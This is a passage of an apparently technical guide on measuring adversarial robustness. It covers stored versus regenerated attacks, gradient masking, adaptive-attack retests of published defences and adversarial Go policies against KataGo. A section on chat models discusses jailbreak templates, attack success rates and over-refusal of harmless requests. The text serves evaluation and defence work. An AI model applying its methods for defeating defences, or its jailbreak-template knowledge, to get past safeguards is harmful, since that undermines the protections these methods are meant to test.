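The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy isn't fixed, however. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a training method that mixes clean images with images attacked at several budgets. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the developers increased the share of clean images by the same step for two networks. In the smaller network, clean accuracy rose from 92.1% to 92.8% and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.5% to 44.9%. In the larger network, clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.6%, but robust accuracy fell from 48.3% to 46.6%.

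Better methods and larger networks can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's collection has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. A drop in clean accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a change has made a model more robust, and a developer can't excuse every drop as necessary for robustness.

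### Ordinary errors and attack-caused errors

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* splits robust error, the share of items that a model fails under attack, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of items that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but wrong under attack. The table shows both errors for the two models in the invented 1,000-item example and for a third model, which the developer trained using a more aggressive form of adversarial training.

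| | Right on clean items | Wrong without an attack | Broken by the attack | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 900 | 100 | 450 | 450 (45.0%) |
| Modified model | 840 | 160 | 360 | 480 (48.0%) |
| Third model | 700 | 300 | 252 | 448 (44.8%) |

The attack breaks 90 fewer items on the modified model, but the model gets 60 more wrong without any attack, so the net gain is 30 items.

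Conditional attack success leaves the ordinary errors out. It is the share of attacks that succeed among items the model first answered correctly:

$$S = \frac{\text{items broken by the attack}}{\text{items right without it}}, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-S)$$

For the original model, *S* is 450/900, or 50%. For the modified model it is 360/840, or 42.9%. The modified model did better than the original on both measures. The third model has an *S* of 252/700, or 36%, which is the best of the three, but its robust accuracy is the worst. A developer could therefore report a 14-point improvement over the original model by giving only *S*, or a slight decline by giving only robust accuracy.

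*S* could have improved without any item becoming safer. Suppose that the third model behaves exactly like the original, except that it gets 200 more items wrong on clean data. If the attack could already break 198 of those items, they now count as ordinary errors instead of successful attacks. That leaves 700 items right on clean data and 448 right under attack, which are the third model's scores.

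A tester can check for this by computing *S* for both models on the items that both get right without an attack. In the case just described, there are 700 such items, and the attack breaks the same 252 on the original model and the third, so *S* is 36% for both and the apparent improvement disappears. Su and colleagues' 327 photographs served the same purpose. This check leaves out every item that the change made the model get wrong without an attack, so the tester still has to report clean accuracy.

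Carlini and colleagues' warning about losing clean accuracy where attacks are rare can be put in numbers. If a share *q* of inputs comes from attackers, and every mistake costs the same, the expected number of correct answers per 1,000 inputs is

$$900 - 450\,q \ \text{(original)}, \qquad 840 - 360\,q \ \text{(modified)}$$

The modified model does better than the original only when *q* is above two thirds. The change could be worthwhile in a spam filter or a malware detector, where attackers may send much of the traffic or one missed attack does far more harm than one ordinary mistake. The third model does worse than the original at every value of *q*.

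The two measures also diverge on real networks. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports results for ReBAT, an adversarial training method, with and without a stronger attack later in training. The stronger attack lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 77.57%. Robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, rose from 50.72% to 50.91%. On the 10,000 test images, that is 452 fewer correct classifications without an attack and 19 more under attack. Telling whether the gain of 19 is more than chance would take a paired test on the same images. Yet conditional attack success fell from 38.2% to 34.4%, which looks like solid progress.

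The same table includes the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, which fell from 66.4% to 64.2%. This average is not neutral, because it equals the expected accuracy when half of all inputs are attacks. Few systems face so high a share of attacks. With the numbers above, the stronger training attack would raise expected accuracy only if attackers sent at least about 96% of the inputs.

### Effective and relative robustness

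Models also fail on data that nobody has attacked. A classifier trained on ImageNet does worse on sketches of the same kinds of objects, or on new photographs of them collected in a different way. Researchers call this kind of change in the data a distribution shift, and many papers call a model robust because its accuracy on shifted data went up.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that models often gain accuracy on shifted data simply because they have become better at ordinary photographs too. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on shifted data but loses 14 points to the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

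To allow for ordinary accuracy, they plotted 78 models trained without any special attempt at robustness. On several shifts, a model's standard accuracy predicted its shifted accuracy very closely. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model exceeds that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

The function β is the prediction fitted to the ordinary models. A model with no special robustness has a ρ of about zero, however accurate it is.

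Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, published a fitted line that makes it possible to work this out by hand. It uses the average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and objects in unusual positions:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.76\,\text{logit}(x) - 1.49, \qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and the models fall much closer to a straight line after this stretching. Suppose a developer changes a model and its ImageNet accuracy rises from 76% to 80%:

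1. The logit of 0.76 is 1.153. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.614, which converts back to 35.1%.
2. The logit of 0.80 is 1.386. The same steps give −0.436, or 39.3%.

If the model's accuracy on shifted data rises from 35.1% to 39.3%, the gain of about four points is what the line predicts for any model that improved this much on ordinary photographs. Effective robustness is zero both before and after the change. The model is more useful on the shifted data, but the developer can't claim that the change made it more resistant to the shift.

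Effective robustness can mislead on its own too, because a change can raise it while making the model worse on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the plain before-and-after difference on shifted data:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

Here *f* is the original model and *f′* the modified one. They call a change useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

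Adversarial training failed this test on a set of video frames. Taori and colleagues scored each model on the frame it did worst on among the near-identical neighbours of a labelled frame. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, meaning they coped with small changes between frames better than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But for ResNet-50, a common design, their average relative robustness was −8.5 points, meaning they got fewer of these frames right than the ordinary version of the network, which had no protection.

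*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that an even cruder change, mixing a model's answers with random guesses, can also raise its effective robustness. The model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 35.1% on shifted data drops to about 38% and 17.6% if half of its answers are replaced with random labels, which are almost never right. The line predicts only 13.4% on shifted data for a model at 38% on ImageNet, so the altered model has an effective robustness of about +4 points, but its relative robustness is −17.5 points.

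### Fine-tuning CLIP and the choice of baseline data

The largest reported values of effective robustness come from CLIP models. These learn from pairs of images and captions, and classify a photograph by finding the class description that best matches it. Developers often fine-tune them, or train them further, on ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues list accuracies before and after fine-tuning, and the predictions come from their fitted line. The table shows two ResNet-50 models, one first trained on OpenAI's private data and the other on YFCC-15M, a public collection of captioned photographs.

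| | ImageNet | Shifted data | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI data, before fine-tuning | 60% | 44% | 23% | +21 points |
| OpenAI data, after fine-tuning | 76% | 43% | 35% | +8 points |
| YFCC-15M, before fine-tuning | 32% | 18% | 11% | +7 points |
| YFCC-15M, after fine-tuning | 69% | 30% | 29% | +1 point |

Fine-tuning lowered effective robustness in both models. The OpenAI model gained 16 points on ImageNet and none on shifted data. The YFCC model gained 12 points on shifted data, even though its effective robustness fell almost to zero. For a developer who wants a model for new photographs, that large gain matters more than the drop in effective robustness.

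The high starting values also depend on the line's use of ImageNet accuracy as the measure of ordinary performance. Before fine-tuning, these models had never trained on ImageNet, which is partly why their ImageNet scores are low. A lower ImageNet score lowers the line's prediction, making it easier for a model to exceed.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was made from YFCC. In each case, the advantage went to the models that hadn't trained on the kind of data in the standard test.

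Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two standard tests at once, one for each source of training data:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

Here *x* and *y* are the model's accuracies on the two tests, and the fit determines the weights and the constant. With ImageNet as the only standard test, average effective robustness was 2.59 points for the YFCC models and 5.96 for models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images. With both tests, these averages fell to 0.77 and 0.00. Adding the second test also improved predictions of accuracy on a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, raising the share of variation explained among the ImageNet and LAION models from 22% to 98%.

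The remedy requires knowing what each model trained on, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it properly to OpenAI's original CLIP models. It also doesn't settle how to treat a test set when the training data may already include similar images. In a before-and-after comparison, if the change adds new training data, as fine-tuning does, a shift in effective robustness may come from the choice of standard test. Relative robustness doesn't have this problem, because it compares two scores on the same shifted data and involves no prediction.

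### Why attacks follow no such line

Miller and colleagues explain that there is no similar line for ℓ∞ attacks, so a tester can't look up the robust accuracy to expect at a given clean accuracy. Ordinary training leaves models with almost no robust accuracy, however accurate they are on clean inputs, while adversarial training and other defences can give similarly accurate models substantial robust accuracy.

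Their theoretical model suggests why natural shifts behave differently. Suppose that a classifier separates two classes using one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a shift moves the data partly in a random direction. With so many dimensions, the random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so that part of the shift barely affects it. The rest of the shift affects all classifiers in the same predictable way. An attacker instead looks for the direction that a particular model depends on, which may be very different for two models with equal clean accuracy.

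Even without an attacker, accuracy on new data may not follow a straight line when plotted against accuracy on familiar data, so it's worth checking for one before using it to make predictions. Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect linear fit across 1,060 models when they replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with a newly collected set. But on tissue slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data, models with about 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. With that much spread, the difference between measured and predicted accuracy would have no useful meaning.

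### Over-refusal in language models

For chat models, the counterpart of lost clean accuracy is over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. A tester measures it by sending both models the same harmless requests and counting each model's refusals.

Suppose that testers attack a chat model once with each of 200 forbidden requests, send it 1,000 harmless ones, and do the same after two different safety changes:

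| | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 of 200 (30%) | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
| After change A | 30 of 200 (15%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |
| After change B | 30 of 200 (15%) | 960 of 1,000 (96%) |

Changes A and B produce the same attack success rate, but a developer could get change A's results by tossing a coin for each request and refusing on heads, which halves both the successful attacks and the useful answers. This is the chat-model version of mixing a classifier's answers with random guesses. Change B also halves the successful attacks but removes only about 2% of the useful answers, so its refusals must depend to some extent on whether a request is forbidden or harmless.

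The coin toss would also do little to stop anyone who tries more than once. If a prompt works on the original model and the coin is the only new obstacle, the coin has about a one in a thousand chance of blocking ten attempts in a row.

The result depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. A model may answer every question about cooking and still refuse a museum curator who needs a caption for a photograph of a napalm attack. Requests that resemble forbidden ones are the most likely to reveal over-refusal, but they exaggerate how often ordinary users will meet it. A sample of everyday requests gives a better estimate of the frequency, but can miss the problem if few of them come near a forbidden subject. Testers who want to detect over-refusal and estimate how often users will meet it need both sets, and must use the same ones before and after the change.

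Safety training can damage a model's knowledge as well as cause refusals. If it damages the model's knowledge of chemistry, the model may comply with a request for a dangerous recipe but get the recipe wrong. A judge who looks for usable instructions will count this as a failed attack, although the model is just as willing to help as before. The immediate danger may well be lower, but the developer would be wrong to credit the safeguard. Testing the model before and after training on harmless chemistry questions of similar difficulty would reveal the lost knowledge.

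Some safeguards have an adjustable threshold, which makes a fairer comparison possible. For example, a filter might give each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and block everything above 70. Lowering the threshold to 50 will usually block more attacks and more harmless requests, without making the filter better at telling them apart. To compare an old filter with a new one, a tester can set each threshold so that both block the same share of harmless requests, say 1%, and compare the attack success rates. The tester should choose the thresholds on one set of harmless requests and check the 1% rate on another, because a threshold tuned to one set may block a larger share of new harmless requests.

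## Reusing old adversarial examples or making new ones

Scoring both models on "the same evaluation data" can mean running a new attack on each model from the same clean inputs (a regenerated attack) or giving both models the same attacked inputs, usually ones made against the original model (a stored attack). Stored attacks take much less compute, but they tend to make the modified model look more robust than it is.

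### Why stored attacks favour the modified model

In the invented 1,000-item example, the tester attacked each model afresh. Suppose the tester also saves both sets of attacked inputs and shows each set to the other model:

| | Inputs altered to fool the original model | Inputs altered to fool the modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 450 right | 760 right |
| Modified model | 780 right | 480 right |

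The measured gain is 3 points (450 to 480) with regenerated attacks and 33 points (450 to 780) with attacks stored from the original model. With attacks stored from the modified model, the same change would look like a loss of 28 points (760 to 480).

Each model does badly on inputs that someone altered to fool it, and the stored inputs were altered to fool the original model, not the modified one. Many attacks also stop as soon as the model's answer changes, which leaves the input just past the original model's decision boundary. Almost any change to the model moves that boundary a little, so the modified model classifies some of the stored inputs correctly, even if an attacker could find new mistakes just as easily as before.

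If *f* is the original model, *f′* is the modified one, and *s*(*f′* | *f*) is the accuracy of *f′* on inputs altered to fool *f*, then

$$\underbrace{s(f'\mid f)-s(f\mid f)}_{\text{stored: }+33} \;=\; \underbrace{s(f'\mid f')-s(f\mid f)}_{\text{regenerated: }+3} \;+\; \underbrace{s(f'\mid f)-s(f'\mid f')}_{\text{old attacks that don't transfer: }+30}$$

The bias is worse when testers save only the attacks that worked. The original model then fails on every saved attack, so the modified model can't do worse. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, which adds a further problem. Suppose that each of 100 jailbreak prompts has a 30% chance of working on any one try. The tester runs each prompt once, saves the 30 that work, trains the model, and finds that only 9 of them still work. The tester would expect the same drop without any training, since each saved prompt still has only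 a 30% chance of working. Rerunning the saved prompts on the original model would reveal this.

### A new random seed looks like a defence

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, measured how large the bias can be. They trained BERT, a language model, to label text as positive or negative, and attacked it with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms until the model's answer changes. Then they retrained it on the same data with a new random seed (the number that determines a computer's random choices), which should not make a model more robust.

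| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on stored attacks | Accuracy on regenerated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, original BERT | 92.0% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| SST-2, new seed | 91.1% | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| IMDB, original BERT | 97.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| IMDB, new seed | 96.7% | 76.6% | 1.6% |

The new seed raised accuracy on stored attacks by 40 points on SST-2, a test of 1,821 short texts, and by 73 points on the longer texts of IMDB. Accuracy on regenerated attacks fell slightly on both. A second new seed gave nearly the same results, and the gains on stored attacks were also large with a different language model and with a different synonym attack.

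Si and colleagues call reusing old adversarial examples static attack evaluation and making new ones targeted attack evaluation. They found published papers that used each procedure, and had to email some of the researchers to learn which one a paper had used.

A developer who can only run stored attacks can use a reseeded copy of the original model as a control. Suppose that this copy gets 750 of the stored inputs right in the 1,000-item example. The modified model's 780 is then only 30 more than the result of a change that shouldn't affect robustness. Most of the 33-point gain is therefore spurious, though this comparison doesn't measure resistance to new attacks.

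Regenerated attacks can still show an improvement. Si and colleagues trained another language model, RoBERTa, on attacked texts and on blends of pairs of training examples. Its accuracy on IMDB under regenerated TextFooler attacks rose from 6.4% to 51.8%. Training with the attacked texts but without the blends raised it only to 12.5%.

### Training on a fixed set of attacks

A fixed set of attacks can also fail when used for training. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could shift six numeric fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

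Rivas and Frank compared three kinds of training. Ordinary training used only clean records. Fixed-copy training added ten attacked copies of the data, all made against a frozen, ordinarily trained model. Fresh-attack training was standard adversarial training, with new attacks at every step. They then ran new attacks against each finished model. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and on low earners, so random guessing scores 50%.

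| | Clean records | Regenerated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% |
| Logistic regression, fixed copies | 69.6% | 29.6% |
| Logistic regression, fresh attacks | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| Small neural network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| Small neural network, fixed copies | 78.6% | 4.5% |
| Small neural network, fresh attacks | 77.5% | 74.2% |

Training on fixed copies was worse than no defence. The attack broke 94% of the neural network's correct answers after this training, compared with 19% after ordinary training.

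A likely cause is that the fixed copies revealed the labels. To fool a logistic regression, an attacker shifts the records of all high earners in one direction and those of all low earners in the opposite direction. A model trained on ten such copies can learn to infer the label from the shift. A new attack then shifts the records in whatever direction fools this model, and the learned rule gives the wrong answer. Confirming this would take a separate experiment. If this explanation is right, a stored test made with the same frozen model would be badly misleading, because the shifts in the test records would also reveal the labels. Higher accuracy on stored attacks than on clean records would be a warning sign.

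The experiment used one dataset and a fairly weak attack with a single random start, and the fixed-copy figures are averages, with no results given for individual runs. Still, the differences of 42 and 70 points between fixed copies and fresh attacks are far larger than the variation between runs of fresh-attack training, which was under one point.

But making new attacks throughout training doesn't always work better. When Si and colleagues made new adversarial examples in every pass through the data, RoBERTa's accuracy under regenerated TextFooler attacks on SST-2 was 7.7%, compared with 16.8% when they made them all at the start. They suspected that attacks on a partly trained model were too easy to be useful.

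### Old and new opponents in Go

In Go, the attack is an opponent instead of an altered input. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting the way it misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much KataGo searches before it plays.

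KataGo's developer added positions based on this strategy to its training, and the adversary gradually stopped winning. After further training against the defended KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games. That training took more compute per percentage point of win rate than the original attack had, so *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggested that much more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical.

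Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested versions of KataGo with more than twice as much adversarial training. They trained one adversary against the December 2023 version. After the developer added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training, they trained another against the May 2024 version.

| Adversary | KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
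|---|---|---|---|
| Older | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Older | May 2024 | 4,096 | 3% |
| Newer | May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| Newer | December 2023 | 65,536 | 35% |
| Newer | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The older adversary's results suggested that KataGo had almost eliminated the weakness, but the newer adversary won three quarters of its games with another version of the same ring strategy. This doesn't prove that KataGo had become easier to beat, because Tseng and colleagues trained the two adversaries differently. The last two rows also show the opposite bias. The newer adversary did better against the May 2024 KataGo, which it had trained against, than against the previous version, so using it as a stored attack would make the May 2024 version look weaker than its predecessor.

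A change with no defensive purpose can defeat an old adversary too. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different network design and no adversarial training. The original adversary won only 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits. After the adversary was retrained against the new program, it won 78% of games, even with the program at 65,536 visits.

They also trained KataGo for nine rounds that alternated between attack and defence. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but the last adversary won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits. That is well below the original adversary's 97%, even though the last adversary used more computing relative to its target (26%, compared with 10%). The training therefore seems to have made KataGo harder to beat, but by much less than its results against the earlier adversaries suggest.

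### When the older attack is stronger

A regenerated attack can also overstate robustness if the new search goes badly. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did poorly against the KataGo version it had trained on. The final adversary beat all three of those versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the problem was probably the earlier adversaries getting stuck during training rather than the versions being unusually robust.

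Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, found a similar problem in image classifiers trained on one-step gradient attacks. They saved a copy of the network after each pass through the training data and used every copy to generate one-step attacks. The finished network did worse on attacks from the early copies than on attacks from the later ones. In their view, training had weakened the attacks generated from the network without making the network robust.

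They therefore proposed reporting a network's lowest accuracy across attacks from all the saved copies. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, this was 56.1% for ordinary adversarial training and 79.3% for their own method, which also trains on attacks from earlier copies. All these attacks took a single step, so the figures are probably far too high. On CIFAR-100, the lowest accuracy of their method rose from 65.4% to 67.4% when the budget doubled to 16/255, although true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget.

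A stricter rule is to test both models on all the attacked inputs, including those made against the other model, and count an item as safe for a model only if that model gets every version of it right. In the 1,000-item example, the original model might pass on 440 items and the modified model on 465. Each count is at least as close to the true number of safe items as the count from regenerated attacks alone. An adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence, might lower both counts further.

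### Leakage between training and test attacks

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test attacks. The simplest case is an attacked input that appears in both the training and test sets. A less obvious case is when a developer makes ten attacked versions of each photograph and splits all the versions at random, so that versions of the same photograph end up in both sets. Splitting the clean photographs before attacking them prevents this.

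Jailbreak prompts often come from templates, such as a story in which a character needs forbidden instructions. Suppose a developer combines 20 templates with 50 forbidden requests to make 1,000 prompts. If 800 randomly chosen prompts go into training, almost every template and request in the other 200 will be familiar. The developer can instead reserve 5 templates and 10 requests for testing:

| | Requests used in training | New requests |
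|---|---|---|
| Templates used in training | 600 prompts, for training | 150 prompts |
| New templates | 200 prompts | 50 prompts |

If the attack success rate falls on the 150 prompts but not on the 200, the model has probably learned to recognise the templates. The reverse pattern probably means it has learned to refuse those particular requests. The 50 prompts with both a new template and a new request are the hardest test of whether the training carries over, but they are a small sample, so a developer who relies on them should make more.

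Regenerating the attack doesn't remove every kind of leakage. Si and colleagues added TextFooler examples to RoBERTa's training data and then attacked the finished model with TextFooler. The test texts were new, but the attack method was the one used in training, so the 51.8% is weak evidence about unfamiliar attack types. In one comparison, Vivek and colleagues trained a network on attacks made against itself and two other networks, then tested it with attacks from a network they had kept out of training. Tseng and colleagues likewise tested the KataGo from their nine-round experiment against adversaries they had trained separately. One of these won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

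Developers can also leak information about the test set by choosing between models. If they train ten versions and keep the one that does best on the test attacks, its score will partly reflect luck. Choosing with a separate validation set avoids this. Rivas and Frank used 60% of their records for training, 20% for choosing which saved version of each model to keep, and 20% for the final test.

### What stored attacks are good for

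*Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models* (Chen, 2021) ranks performance on test sets made in advance as the lowest of four levels of robustness, below performance against attacks optimised for the model. Stored attacks are still worth keeping because they take little computation to reuse. Training the newer Go adversary took 293 days on one graphics processor, on top of the training it started from, while reusing the older one only meant playing more games. For an image classifier, a 20-step PGD attack needs 20 gradient calculations per image, while a stored image needs a single forward pass.

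Stored attacks are also repeatable because each version of a model receives exactly the same inputs, so differences between versions can't come from a lucky or unlucky search. This makes stored attacks suitable for checking every new release for old failures. A stored attack that works on the modified model shows a real failure, but a slightly different attack might still work when the stored one doesn't.

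For this kind of check, developers should keep the attacks that the original model resisted as well as those that fooled it. In the 1,000-item example, the modified model's 780 correct answers might consist of 360 of the 550 stored inputs that the original got wrong and 420 of the 450 it got right. The change would then have fixed 360 failures and introduced 30 new ones, which a developer who had saved only the 550 failures would miss.

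A stored set of adversarial examples becomes less informative once developers train on it. They can still use it to check that old repairs hold, as KataGo's repairs did against the older adversary. But to estimate how the model will handle other attacks, they need examples from outside the training data. Published jailbreak prompts are especially hard to keep out of a language model's training data, because developers can collect them unknowingly along with other text from the web.

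## Making the attack equally strong against both models

Running a new attack against each model avoids the bias of stored attacks, but the same attack with the same settings can still test one model much less severely than the other. Suppose the tester in the 1,000-item example repeats PGD with more steps:

| PGD steps | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 450 right | 480 right |
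| 100 | 446 right | 441 right |
| 1,000 | 445 right | 402 right |

With 20 steps, PGD breaks nearly every item it can break on the original model, but many items on the modified model break only with more steps. The modified model withstands the attack on 30 more items than the original at 20 steps, but on 43 fewer at 1,000.

In this example, the change only slowed the attack down. A change can also disable an attack, so extra steps don't help even though adversarial examples still exist. The usual cause is gradient masking, which also misled CLEVER in Goodfellow's staircase example. PGD then fails because the gradient is missing or misleading, but an attacker who finds the right direction another way can still fool the model. Carlini and colleagues warn that even the best attacks may work badly against a new defence if testers keep the default settings, because researchers chose those settings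 for older defences.

### Gradient masking after single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training can cause gradient masking if the attack used in training is too simple. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied an Inception-v3 network adversarially trained on ImageNet. The training attack computed the gradient once and took a single step towards the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which takes much less compute than PGD.

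The table gives accuracy under attack on 10,000 photographs at a budget of 16/256. Both networks classified 78.0% of clean photographs correctly.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, as in training | 30.4% | 73.4% | +43.0 points |
| A small random step, then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% | +15.2 points |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% | +28.0 points |
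| Strongest of 20 attacks made on other networks | 48.8% | 59.2% | +10.4 points |

Testing with the training attack greatly overstates the improvement. If each network is tested against the strongest attack in the table, accuracy rises from 13.7% to 35.2%, a gain of 21.5 points instead of 43. Even that figure is too high, because the network remained vulnerable to attacks with more steps.

Training lowers the loss on whatever images the attack produces. A network can achieve this by becoming robust to every alteration within the budget, or by making the attack produce harmless alterations. In the second case,

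$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\text{one step}},\,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The left-hand side is the only part that training measures, and it is small in both cases.

Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of the second case. On the ordinary network, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach, but after adversarial training it reached only 7%. The average size of the gradients had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, so they hadn't vanished. But the loss curved so sharply near each photograph that the gradient there poorly predicted how the loss changed across the rest of the budget. A small random step helped so much because it moves the attack away from this region. Attacks made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks, producing a 31.1% error rate on an ordinary Inception-v4, compared with 39.2%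 for attacks made on the ordinary Inception-v3.

Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way scored above 90% against the new attack, but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

Ensemble adversarial training is a partial remedy. It adds attacked images made on other, fixed networks to the training data, and the network in training can't weaken those attacks. One network trained this way scored 56.7% against a one-step attack made using its own gradients, compared with 73.4% for the earlier method. Against the strongest attack from other networks, it scored 66.6%, compared with 59.2% for the earlier method. A developer who switched methods would see the score fall by about 17 points with the first attack and rise by about 7 with the second. The new network was still about as vulnerable as the old one to stronger attacks that used its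 own gradients.

### Adaptive attacks and the retests of 2018 and 2020

Researchers have used adaptive attacks to retest published defences, usually with much worse results than the original papers reported.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods resisted white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's parameters, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masking gradients, through operations such as rounding, added randomness, or chains of calculations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

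*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested thirteen newer defences and got around all of them. By then, nearly every paper on a new defence included some kind of adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But many of the original papers had reused an attack that worked on an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

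The table shows some of the claims and retests. The CIFAR-10 results use a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Retested |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
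| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so the attacker has no usable gradient. Adding it to adversarial training seemed to raise robust accuracy from about 50% to 80%, but the combination reached only 30% in the retest, which means the change had made the model easier to break. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training with an attack too weak to prepare the model for theirs.

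k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about and the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues overcame this by averaging the gradients at 20,000 randomly chosen points near the image.

Tramèr and colleagues also retested a detector called *The Odds are Odd*, which adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's logits change too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. It caught none in the retest, which used adversarial examples whose logits matched those of a genuine image from another class and stayed stable under noise.

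These retests show that a large gain can disappear completely, even if it was measured with an attempt at an adaptive attack. They don't give the failure rate of defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, although they didn't drop any after seeing the results. They also left open whether some version of these techniques could work.

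Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two ICLR defences that didn't rely on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute the claims made for it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in tests, but says it scales poorly with model size and doesn't carry over to other threat models.

### AutoAttack and the worst result for each input

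Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a standard test that needs no tuning. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with the usual loss.** This version of PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising often enough, then continues from the best point found so far.
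- **APGD with a different loss.** This attack tries nine wrong labels for each image.
- **FAB.** This attack searches for the smallest successful alteration, also with nine wrong labels.
- **Square Attack.** This attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The second loss addresses a simple form of gradient masking. If *z* is a network's logits and *p* the probabilities it computes from them, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

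$$\nabla L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

Suppose the logits for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 87%, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any answer, but the probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. Every term in the formula then becomes zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

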